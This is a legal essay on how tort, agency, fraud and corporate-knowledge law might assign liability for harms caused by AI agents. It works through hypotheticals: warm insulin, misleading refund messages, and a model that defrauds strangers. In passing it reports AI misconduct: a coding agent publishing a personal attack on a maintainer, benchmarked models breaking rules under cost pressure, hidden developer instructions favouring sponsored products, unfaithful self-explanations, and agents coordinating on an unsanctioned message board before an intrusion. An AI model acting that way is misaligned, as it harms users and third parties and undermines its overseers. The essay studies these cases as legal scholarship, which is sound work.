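The comparison with contractors is less convincing for a business. It implies that a company can reduce its responsibility by giving its agent a vague goal and ignoring how the agent pursues it. The ordinary test is whether the company has the right to control the agent, even if it never uses that right. The delivery company could have changed the agent's instructions at any moment, which it could not do with an outside courier firm. *Acting with AI* partly avoids the problem by placing liability on whichever developer or deployer left the agent's powers unconstrained. In the medicines example, that includes the delivery company, which set the permissions.

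Cases where an agent really does drift from its task are harder to classify. In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had allowed it to find bugs, respond to comments and write a blog, and did not read the post before it went out. One could call the attack a frolic, because nobody wanted it, or an overzealous attempt to get the code accepted, which was the agent's job. Employers have long faced similar claims over staff who lose their tempers with customers.

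For a human employee, a court would look at what the person was trying to do. Cheong and colleagues argue that this inquiry does not carry over to AI agents, which do not get drunk or tired or run private errands, the failings that usually take an employee outside the scope of employment. They conclude that the doctrine does not fit. One could instead conclude that if an agent has no purposes of its own, it can hardly ever go on a frolic, so its employer would be liable for almost everything it did. The doctrine would still work, but the scope requirement would no longer limit liability much.

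Under *Bushey*, a court could limit liability without having to determine an agent's intent. It could ask whether the harm was characteristic of the activity, which here means running an agent of that kind with that kind of goal. Misleading customers to meet a cost target would very likely qualify, given how often the models in the benchmark by Li and colleagues broke rules under similar pressure. A dispatch agent that spontaneously hacked into a bank might not. The harms considered characteristic would change as evidence about agents accumulated, so companies would have trouble predicting their liability at first.

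Better records of what an agent was allowed to do would also help. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would require consumer-facing agents to work under documented, limited and revocable authorization and to keep records of their actions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The written authorization would resemble a job description. But a company could draft it narrowly so it could later argue that anything harmful was out of scope. Courts would need to remember that forbidding an act has never been enough to put it outside a human employee's job.

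### Developer or deployer as employer

A dispatcher normally has one employer, but an AI agent gets its dispositions from the developer's training, its goal from the deployer, and often further instructions from an integrator in between. Cheong and colleagues argue that this does not fit the two-party relationship that agency law assumes, because control is divided among companies and the person using the agent can see or change very little of it.

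*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) describes developers as "shadow principals" whose influence over an agent is persistent, extensive and hidden, though incomplete, even while the agent supposedly acts for its user alone. For example, a developer can give a shopping agent instructions, hidden from the shopper, to favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. There is some evidence that models would follow such instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models in which the majority recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

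Existing agency law has no category for this kind of party. Lee would adapt its tools, including the duty of loyalty, to cover developers. That would mainly protect users from developers, but the patient and the refund customers are outside that arrangement and need to know whom to sue.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, suggest that courts stop trying to work out who caused what and instead impose strict or no-fault liability on the enterprise. This is simpler for victims, but when several enterprises are involved, someone still has to decide which one pays.

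Courts have dealt with divided control before, in cases about borrowed employees. A construction firm hires a crane and its operator, the operator drops a load on someone, and each firm says he was working for the other. Under the Restatement, liability should fall on the employer in the better position to prevent the injury, and sometimes on both.

This test may give different answers for the two harms in the medicines example. The delivery company knew that it carried insulin and that some of its vans had no cooling, while the developer had no particular reason to know either. The delivery company is therefore the natural employer of the agent that loaded the van. The answer is less clear for the refund messages. The company could have read them, but a tendency to mislead people under cost pressure comes at least partly from training, and the developer can test for it once on behalf of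 every customer.

The developer would fairly reply that it is a supplier, like the factory that built the crane, and this is why most claims against developers rely on products liability. But unlike a crane manufacturer, many developers keep running the model on their own servers after the sale and can update, restrict or withdraw it. On Diamantis's test, the developer could count as a second employer if its control and its licence fees were both substantial, though a fee for a widely used model may be a small benefit from any one agent.

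*Mobley v. Workday* is the American case closest to testing these questions, although it concerns discrimination, not tort. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for northern California, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of screening and rejecting applicants.

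The agent in the ruling is Workday the company, not its software. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents, so the theory makes the vendor itself liable, whereas *respondeat superior* would make its customers liable for what the vendor did. An injured patient has no comparable statute to use against a model developer. Still, the judge considered the function the software performed and saw no good reason to treat a rejection by software differently from a rejection by a person.

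The claims survived another attempt to dismiss them in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. She is scheduled to hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

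Workday's defense relies heavily on the argument that control over hiring is divided. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organizations use its software, each customer chooses and configures the features, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday argues that whether it acted as an agent can therefore be judged only one job at a time. If the judge agrees, the agency theory will still be available, but few applicants will be able to afford to use it. The refund customers, with $150 each at stake, would face the same problem.

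### Autonomy as a defense

Lawmakers have taken away the argument that nobody is responsible because the AI acted by itself, but they have mostly avoided deciding whether an AI agent resembles an employee. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on October 1, 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls it the strictest such provision in any state.

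AB 316 creates no new liability, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that it did not cause the harm, or that someone else was at fault. In a California court, the delivery company could not defend itself merely by saying that the agent chose the uncooled van, but it could argue that the developer should have trained the model to ask about temperature. As *Acting with AI* notes, the statute does not settle how to divide responsibility between the parties. If the company had taken every reasonable precaution, the patient would still lose a negligence claim against it.

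Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, took the same position at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He said that talking about AI agents as if they were people was an attempt to shield companies from liability. He argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. The remark carries some weight because Ferguson had been reluctant to blame AI developers. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented in 2024 from an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and that the agency later vacated the order under Ferguson's leadership.

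His comparison works best when the agent does what somebody told it to, and nobody told the delivery company's agent to discourage refund claims. This may not matter under the FTC Act, because the FTC can act against a misleading business practice without proving that anyone intended to mislead. It could pursue the delivery company over the refund messages without deciding whether the agent was a tool or an employee. But the 4,000 customers cannot sue under that statute themselves, and in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's power to recover money for consumers.

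## When an agent's act counts as a wrong

Even if a court treated software as an employee, it would have to decide whether the software had committed a tort, since *respondeat superior* requires one. Showing that the agent met its specification does not settle this, because a human clerk can follow her instructions exactly and still defraud someone. The obvious test is whether the victim could sue a person who did the same thing.

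A 2025 Rhode Island bill would write this test into law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bill would make developers of certain models strictly liable to injured outsiders if an adult of sound mind who acted as the model did would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. Colorado avoided comparing the model to a person in a 2026 law on automated decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) says that law divides fault in certain discrimination cases among developers and deployers, so a court can look only at what the companies did.

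### Intention without a mind

Fraud is the harder tort to apply to software, because it depends on what the speaker knew and whether the speaker intended the listener to rely on the statement. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that companies could escape liability by using software wherever the law requires intent.

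O'Keefe and colleagues answer with a functional account, which defines an intention by its role in behavior, regardless of whether anyone experiences it. On this account, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do things that further some end and avoid things that would frustrate it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote that article, takes the same view in his own *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He gives the example of a model that hires a hitman. He thinks a system that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

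Courts already find intent without examining what anyone actually thought. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer. This approach is easier to justify in contract law, which mainly protects the person who relied on the words, than in fraud, which also condemns the speaker. But courts do convict corporations of crimes that require intent, even though a corporation, like an AI agent, has no mind.

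Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the system's initiative, its persistence toward a goal, whether its design invites reliance, its opacity, and the setting in which the deployer uses it. Initiative and persistence are good evidence of an agent's goal. Opacity and setting seem to have more to do with how badly a victim needs a remedy, and a court that counted them could find intent in a system that had only made a mistake that was hard to explain.

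O'Keefe and colleagues suggest more direct evidence, including the agent's instructions, training methods and written reasoning. A court could also presume that an agent "knows" whatever information it received during the task. The written reasoning needs caution because, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a model's explanation of its own decision can be plausible whether or not it is true. Many human defendants also give plausible explanations that may not be true, which is one reason courts compare what people say with what they did.

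Legal scholars have not settled how to establish a mental state. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of participants on the issue. For humans, participants split evenly between looking for a real inner state and choosing the state that best explains the behavior. For AI systems, most preferred the second approach, though many still doubted that AI has mental states at all.

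### The refund messages as a half-truth

The statement that refunds "cannot be guaranteed" was true, but American fraud law also covers half-truths, which are true statements that the speaker knows are misleading because of what they leave out. A clerk who knew that the company paid valid claims and chose those words to make customers give up would have committed fraud.

On the functional account, the customers would try to prove the same things about the agent. If it had the claims records, it had the information that made the sentence misleading. The logs might also show its aim, for example if it tried several wordings and kept the one after which the fewest people claimed, or if it explained the rules plainly whenever no money was at stake. Either pattern would suggest that the agent used the sentence to discourage claims. If it used the phrase everywhere, only because the phrase is common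 in customer-service writing, the messages would look careless rather than fraudulent.

Ayres and Balkin offer the customers an easier way to establish intent. They would have courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The law often requires proof of a person's actual state of mind to protect liberty and avoid deterring lawful speech, but they point out that software has no liberty to protect. This is a good reason not to give software the benefit of the doubt. But in fraud cases, the presumption could lead courts to treat almost any foreseeable error as a deliberate lie, including the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer. Ayres and Balkin avoid that result in their own example, a chatbot that falsely says someone committed crimes, by treating it as a problem of careless design.

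The functional account requires more proof but limits fraud to cases that look like fraud. If the logs supported a fraud claim and a court accepted vicarious liability, the customers could recover their money without showing that any company employee knew what the messages were doing.

### Careless software

Negligence appears to suit software better, because it measures conduct against an external standard and does not require a guilty mind. That standard is a judgment about how people ought to behave. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a grocery store cleaning up a spill. A court can find out how long other stores take, but it still has to decide how long is acceptable.

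Ramakrishnan accepts that a model can sometimes be "negligent" in a recognizable sense. If it learns that a user is probably suicidal and then tells her the heights of nearby tall buildings, it has plausibly given a serious risk too little weight. In other cases a model produces an answer, such as a medical diagnosis, without any deliberation that a court could follow. He thinks the question of whether such a model took care is difficult to answer in practice and may not even make sense.

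A court could avoid the problem by counting injuries. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes calling an algorithm negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than human and AI actors taken together in the same type of conduct. He thinks a purely human standard would be too low, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. A purely AI standard often fails for lack of comparable systems.

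The baseline is a weighted average. Let *h* be the human injury rate, *a* the average rate for AI systems, and *s* the share of the activity that AI systems carry out. Then

baseline = (1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*.

Suppose that human dispatchers cause 10 injuries per 100,000 deliveries and AI agents cause 4 on average. When agents handle a tenth of all deliveries, the baseline is 9.4, so an agent that causes 8 injuries per 100,000 passes. When agents handle half, the baseline falls to 7 and the same agent fails. The standard becomes stricter as AI improves and spreads, which Diamantis considers one of its main advantages. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the proposal as a middle ground between strict liability and ordinary fault, and notes that courts could apply it without examining how an inscrutable system works.

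Diamantis's standard would leave some victims without compensation. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, he confirmed that if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, its maker would owe nothing as long as the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline. A human driver who runs a red light, by contrast, is negligent on that occasion, however much safer than average she has been. This difference is in tension with Diamantis's argument that courts should treat employed algorithms like employees, because a victim's claim would again depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake.

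### Trouble with the baseline

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that the comparison becomes circular. Suppose that nearly all competent doctors use one model to diagnose a certain illness. The model misdiagnoses a patient, and she sues its developer. If the court compares the model's error rate with that of doctors, it is comparing the model with itself and cannot find the model negligent. The patient would have to prove that her own doctor was careless, which would be hard if he did what nearly all competent doctors do.

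The formula has a similar weakness even if people and software work separately. If there is only one model, it exceeds the baseline when *a* > (1 − *s*)*h* + *sa*, which simplifies to *a* > *h* as long as humans do some of the work. The hybrid standard is then just the human standard, which Diamantis considers too low. When humans do none of the work, *s* is 1, the baseline equals *a*, and the model can never exceed it. Several competing models would help, but nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed depend on three model families. A court could freeze the baseline at the human rate from before AI arrived, but that rate would look increasingly lenient as the technology improved.

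Dropping the formula would not remove the circularity entirely. Participants at the law-following workshop discussed research on how human jurors judge whether someone should have taken a precaution. The jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, so if every delivery company used the same model with the same missing check, a jury might well excuse them all.

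Another objection is that a general-purpose agent has no natural comparison group. Ramakrishnan imagines an assistant that runs a smart home and malfunctions, burning the house down. He also imagines a coding agent that is asked to build a replacement for a banned video site and fills it with fabricated illicit pornography. No human does quite the same job as either agent. Comparing the agent with other agents is also difficult, because a court would have to decide whether to include only those with the same architecture or computing power, or only those doing the same task. It would also have to choose between comparing models and comparing whole systems, parts of which another company may have built.

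This objection is weaker for agents that take over an existing job. Human dispatchers also choose vans, so they are an obvious comparison group for the delivery company's agent, but the court still has to define the activity being compared. One of the 80,000 orders put a patient in hospital. If 800 of those orders contained insulin, the injury rate is 1 in 80,000 for medicines generally and 1 in 800 for insulin, and the agent could easily pass on one measure and fail on the other. A single injury is also very weak evidence of either rate.

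The last objection concerns models that act reasonably on bad information. A user asks whether a mushroom is edible, the model answers yes, and the user is poisoned. If the model made the answer up, it can be compared to a professional who invents facts for a client. But if the answer came from a reference database that the developer had attached to the model, a court would have to decide whether the model should have distrusted its own developer. If the court decides it should not have, the model was not negligent, and there is no negligence to attribute to the developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that this should protect a developer that was careless about the database. He concludes that courts should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did.

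He is right that vicarious liability can't replace liability for a company's own carelessness. It has never done so for human employees either. An employer that gives a dispatcher a faulty storage chart is negligent even if she is not, and the patient can sue the employer for that negligence. The mushroom case is therefore a good argument for keeping both claims, but a weaker one against adding vicarious liability.

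### The warm insulin

Both are useful in the patient's claim. Whether the agent was careless depends on what information it had. The fact that insulin needs to stay cool almost certainly appears many times in a language model's training data, and O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that courts might treat such information as known. If the fleet records also listed which vans had no cooling, the agent had the information it needed to recognize the danger. A human dispatcher might be excused for knowing nothing about insulin, but negligence law requires people with unusual knowledge to use it, and a court could reasonably require the same of an agent.

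If the fleet records did not mention cooling, the agent chose sensibly among vans that looked identical. The patient would then have to base any claim on the company's own carelessness.

*Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would handle this case without counting injuries. It defines the developer's duty of care by features such as whether the agent verifies constraints, discloses the limits of its knowledge, checks its assumptions while it works and keeps usable logs. An agent would meet the standard if it stopped to ask whether insulin could travel in an uncooled van, but probably not if it never checked. Courts would examine the step that caused the injury, which is closer to how they judge people. But someone has to decide how often an agent should stop and ask, because an agent that asked about every parcel would not be very useful.

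### The remedial black hole

Ramakrishnan doubts that vicarious liability suits AI developers, but he grants it one significant advantage. It could give a claim to some victims of an agent's apparent wrongdoing who would have none in negligence, even against a plainly careless developer. He calls this gap in negligence the "remedial black hole".

In his central example, a user asks a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds a stranger to do so. The stranger cannot sue the developer for deceit because the developer did not intend the fraud. A negligence claim also fails, because the stranger has lost only money. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client's finances, and a lender who relied on it lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, refused to let the lender recover for negligence because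 it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants.

The same rule applies when the carelessness is an act. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had chartered the boat lost the use of it during the delay. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, denied their claim because they did not own the boat and their contract with its owner gave them no claim against a dock that did not know about the contract.

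Ramakrishnan shows how strange this becomes with an invented case about a stock trader who also trains parrots. One of his parrots escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market, and a listener invests and loses money. The trader owes nothing, even if he could have foreseen the loss. The ordinary duty of care does not distinguish him from an AI developer whose model cheats strangers, though most people would think their positions are very different.

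The liability gap also covers harms other than lost money. Suppose a shop uses an agent to spot and detain shoplifters, and the agent locks in an innocent customer because its developer never tested it properly. The customer may have no negligence claim, because false imprisonment is an intentional tort and courts have mostly refused to recognize a negligent version. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot interacts with him sexually may also have no negligence claim, because the law protects people from carelessly caused emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

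If courts attributed the agent's own "intentional torts" to the company behind it, most of these victims could sue. Some would still have trouble suing everyone at fault, because a testing firm that missed the danger or a supplier of bad training data is hard to treat as the agent's employer. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan would rather broaden negligence law.

The refund customers have a weaker case against the developer than against the delivery company. They may have a claim against the company for negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt*. But they have no relationship with the developer, so *Ultramares* is a major obstacle to suing it for the same thing, even if it never tested whether its model misleads people under cost pressure. Many states also let consumers sue over deceptive business practices without proving fraud, so the gap in liability is smaller than the common law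 alone would suggest.

### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that lawmakers require agents to follow the law in high-stakes settings, above all government, instead of asking after the event whether a person would have committed a tort. A law-following agent would be loyal to its user only within the law. It would refuse illegal orders, and it would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Harm without malfunction usually arises when an agent carries out a lawful order by illegal means.

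The proposal would make an agent a "legal actor", with duties but no rights. In reply to the objection that software is only a tool, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a knife could tell it was about to be used for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

If the law imposed a duty on the agent directly, a court could find that the agent had breached it, which would supply the missing wrong for vicarious liability, and then ask which company should pay. The court might not need to discuss intention. O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of making a misleading written statement to obtain property, an offense that normally requires knowledge or recklessness. They suggest asking instead whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. On that test, the refund messages would very likely count as a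 wrong, regardless of any evidence in the logs about the agent's aims.

Some critics at the workshop feared that talk of an agent's duties would draw attention away from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues had already argued in the original article that developers and users should themselves have to ensure that their agents obey the law. Other critics doubted that a court could fairly judge an agent that had no right to counsel or appeal. The workshop report accepts that agents may need some such rights.

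A more practical difficulty is that an agent can know a rule and still break it. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on models' growing ability to reason about legal texts, but the models in Li and colleagues' benchmark often did things they could recognize as unethical. The insulin case raises a different problem, because "take reasonable care" gives an agent much less guidance than a ban on misleading customers. An agent could follow every specific rule in its instructions and still put a box in the wrong van.

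## The collective knowledge doctrine and what a company knows through its agents

A court that refuses to look for fault in software can still ask what the company behind it knew, and many offenses and civil penalties depend on the answer. The law mostly reserves its harshest consequences, such as prison and triple damages, for people who knew what they were doing or ignored an obvious danger. This protects people who make honest mistakes, but it works less well against companies because they divide work among employees, each of whom may honestly know too little to be guilty.

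In a slightly different version of the insulin delivery, one engineer at the medicines company knows that the dispatch agent ignores temperature, but assumes it only handles tablets. A pharmacist knows that heat spoils insulin, but has never asked how the agent picks vans. The agent's logs show that insulin went out in uncooled vans, but nobody has read them. A billing clerk certifies to a federal health program that the company kept the insulin cold, not knowing that this is false, and the government pays.

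*Respondeat superior* doesn't cover this case. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) explains that a prosecutor who relies on it has to prove that at least one employee satisfied every element of the offense, including the guilty state of mind. The collective knowledge doctrine offers a way around this requirement by adding together what the employees knew.

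### The bank that knew what A, B and C knew

The doctrine is best known from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a single teller at the same branch two to four checks. Each check was for less than $10,000, but together they came to more, and the teller gave him the total in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

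The bank argued that it had nothing to report because no single check exceeded the limit. The court disagreed, since the rules defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash and McDonough had received his in a single transfer. The remaining question was whether the bank had broken the law willfully, which required knowledge of the reporting rule and a specific intent to disobey it.

The trial judge told the jury to consider what the bank knew as an institution. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B knew another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit answered that companies compartmentalize knowledge, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those compartments. It called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for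 a bank organized this way.

The judge's instruction was narrower than its reputation suggests. It let the jury pool what employees knew about the reporting rule. The jury did not need to pool knowledge of the withdrawals, because the teller saw each one in full.

Willfulness needed separate proof. The jury had to find either that some employee willfully failed to file a report, or that the bank as an organization was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The jury heard evidence for both. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately didn't file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff speculated that he was a bookie. Branch managers and head tellers had already been told in a memo to count multiple transactions in one day together.

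The jury convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts but acquitted McDonough and both head tellers who stood trial. The appeals court affirmed. Each count was a felony with a maximum fine of $500,000, although the bank's fine was far below what the law allowed.

Nyquist and colleagues, who work at a law firm that defends companies, read the case as ordinary *respondeat superior* because the court could point to Murphy's deliberate choice. This reading is only partly convincing, because the testimony about her choice concerned one occasion, and the court also held that the jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. The acquittals make it plausible that the jury relied on the bank's indifference, but we can't be sure.

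### Scraps of innocent knowledge

The best-known case in which a court refused to go this far is *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired the company (SAIC) to advise it on rules for recycling radioactive materials. SAIC promised that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies on a recycling project in Tennessee, and one of its vice presidents sat on the board of a trade association that campaigned on the subject. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits false claims for federal money.

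The trial judge told the jury to combine what all of SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found 60 false claims and damages of about $1.97 million. The Act triples damages. With $577,500 in penalties and $78 for breach of contract, the judgment came to $6,499,096.83.

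The D.C. Circuit vacated all of it except the $78 and ordered a new trial on the fraud claims. It quoted another appeals court's warning against proving guilt by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who may never have been in contact. Under the Act, a defendant acts knowingly if it has actual knowledge, deliberately stays ignorant or recklessly disregards the truth. The pool instruction would have let the jury find against SAIC even if no individual knew of both the nuclear contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The court concluded that this would amount to liability for negligence or mistake.

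Some SAIC employees apparently knew about both sides of the business, and the court accepted that a properly instructed jury could have found against the company. The court also left plaintiffs room to argue that a contractor was deliberately ignorant or reckless if its structure prevented it from learning facts that made its claims false. It thought this addressed the First Circuit's concern about companies that compartmentalize knowledge, because Congress had written the statute's definition of knowledge with large companies that avoid learning inconvenient facts in mind.

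A suit over the false insulin certificate would probably depend on that argument. A jury could not add the engineer's knowledge to the pharmacist's, but it could ask why nobody at a medicines company had told its engineers what the vans were carrying, or compared the van records with the certificates. It might also find that the engineer was reckless to assume that the agent carried only tablets, in which case the government would not need to rely on pooled knowledge.

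### Adding up facts and adding up intentions

The two decisions are easier to reconcile if we separate facts from intentions. If the clerk knows about the certificate and the pharmacist knows a fact that makes it false, the company can at least coherently be said to know both facts. A single person who learned both would see the problem. Intentions don't combine in this way. Two employees who each mean to be honest do not together have a dishonest plan, even if a third person could infer one from what they know.

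Courts have been fairly willing to treat a company as knowing everything its employees know between them, but very reluctant to combine employees' intentions in the same way. In *First Equity v. Standard & Poor's* (1988), a federal judge in New York accepted that employees' collective knowledge can be attributed to their company, but did not accept that this gives the company a guilty state of mind that no single employee had.

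The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, came closest to treating a company as willful without showing that any one employee was. Prosecutors told a grand jury that the company could willfully violate pipeline safety law through the actions of all its employees together. In 2015 a federal judge declined to dismiss the indictment. He reasoned that the grand jury could consider whether the combined conduct of employees who knew of a duty and disregarded it showed that the company was willful. But at the trial in 2016, the court told the jury that it could find willfulness only if a particular employee had acted willfully. Nyquist and colleagues note that the older cases behind the 2015 ruling all involved a regulation that required companies to do something, a loose definition of willfulness that included indifference, and facts that suggested more than an innocent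 mistake.

A company that lets agents do regulated work could easily meet those conditions. For example, rules on storing medicines require a company to act, and managers who never check whether the agent follows them may look indifferent. General fraud and theft laws rarely define intent so loosely.

By 2026 the Justice Department had lost much of its interest in the doctrine. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than collective knowledge theories. At a conference that December, he and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual, though Galeotti allowed for exceptions. This is a policy, not a ruling, so a later administration could reverse it, and Nyquist and colleagues note that some limitation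 periods will run past the end of the current administration. The policy also does not bind private plaintiffs.

The doctrine is of limited use to the customers who gave up their refunds. A sympathetic court could combine what the two employees knew about the messages and the payments, and hold that the company knew its statement was misleading. But fraud also requires an intention that the customers rely on the statement, and neither employee had that intention. The customers would do better to show that managers saw refund claims collapse and did not care why.

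### Information that no employee has read

All of these cases concern what people know. The judge in *Bank of New England* described the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their employment. On this traditional view, the medicines company knows that its agent ignores temperature and that heat spoils insulin, but it does not know that the agent used uncooled vans, because that information is only in the logs and no employee knows it.

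Often one person will know the relevant facts. A driver knows whether his van has cooling and may have seen the label on the box. If the company replaces him with an autonomous van, it knows less in the legal sense, even though its records are probably better than before.

Test results are the easiest records to attribute to the company, because somebody usually orders a test and reads the result. Once an engineer has read that the agent ignored temperature in a simulation, the company knows it too. If an automated system runs the test and nobody reads the result, it has the same status as an unread log.

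A court could count some messages between agents toward what a company knows, but not others. One OpenAI team knew about the agents' improvised message board weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, while the leaders who handled a related outage did not. This is almost exactly the situation the First Circuit had in mind, and a court that followed it could combine what the two groups knew. It could not include messages that nobody at OpenAI had read.

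A model's internal state is the weakest candidate for company knowledge. Counting everything in it would be like treating a company as if it knew the contents of every book in its library. What the model learned about insulin in training may affect its internal activity even when its written reasoning never mentions insulin. The delivery company generally cannot inspect that activity, because the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer may be able to inspect it, but would need a reliable way to translate the activity into statements and a reason to look for information about vans.

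### The extended corporate mind

Some scholars think the law should nonetheless count some of this information as the company's knowledge. Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information stored on their servers and "intend" the decisions of their automated systems. He draws on the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, according to which a mind can include outside objects that do some of its work. If a man with a failing memory writes everything in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories, the notebook is arguably part of his mind. A company's databases and algorithms could be part of the company's mind in the same way.

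The core of Diamantis's proposal in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* is that a company that uses algorithms to fill employees' roles should count as having the same mental states as a company that behaves the same way using employees. One of his examples is a bank whose trading algorithm uses confidential information to buy shares. If a human trader did this knowingly, the bank would be liable for insider trading. If the algorithm does it, there may be no employee who knew, and the inquiry stops. Looking for a guilty programmer will not usually help, because an algorithm that teaches itself can cause harm even when everyone involved is innocent.

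O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and others defend a functional account of intention, which locates the intention in the AI agent and then needs a rule to attribute it to the company. Diamantis instead attributes the intention directly to the company, so a court never has to decide whether software has a mind. Judges may find his approach easier to accept because they already attribute mental states to companies.

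The phrase "information stored on their servers" is too broad by itself. A developer that hosts the delivery company's agent may also hold its logs, and would then "know" about the warm insulin and everything else its customers' agents do. The requirement that the algorithm fill an employee's role narrows the phrase considerably. The agent does a dispatcher's job for the delivery company, not for the developer, and a human dispatcher who assigned the vans would have known which ones she had assigned. Parity therefore correctly attributes the missing third fact about the insulin to the delivery company.

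Comparing the agent with human employees helps less with intentions. Clerks who sent the refund messages might have been trying to discourage claims, or they might all have copied a cautious phrase from a template. A court would still have to decide which kind of clerk to compare the agent with, and it would need the same evidence from the logs as under the functional account.

### A formula for corporate knowledge

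Even with parity, a company holds far more information than it could use. A sensible rule would treat a fact as known if someone could have found it in seconds, but probably not if it would have taken a month to find in the archives. Perrier (2025) turns this into a formula in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*.

He calls any procedure for checking a proposition a pipeline. It might be a clerk reading files, or a language model that searches records and summarizes what it finds. Let *T* be the time the pipeline is expected to take, and *T*₀ a reference time that depends on the context. A pipeline can fail to retrieve the right record (with probability *r*), misstate what the record contains (*g*) or wrongly verify the answer (*v*). If these errors are independent, the chance that nothing goes wrong is (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*), and the pipeline's score is

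score = (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*) / (1 + *T*/*T*₀).

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a fast and reliable pipeline scores close to 1. The company's score for a proposition is the score of the best pipeline available to it. The company counts as knowing the proposition if its score reaches a threshold, which a court would set according to the stakes.

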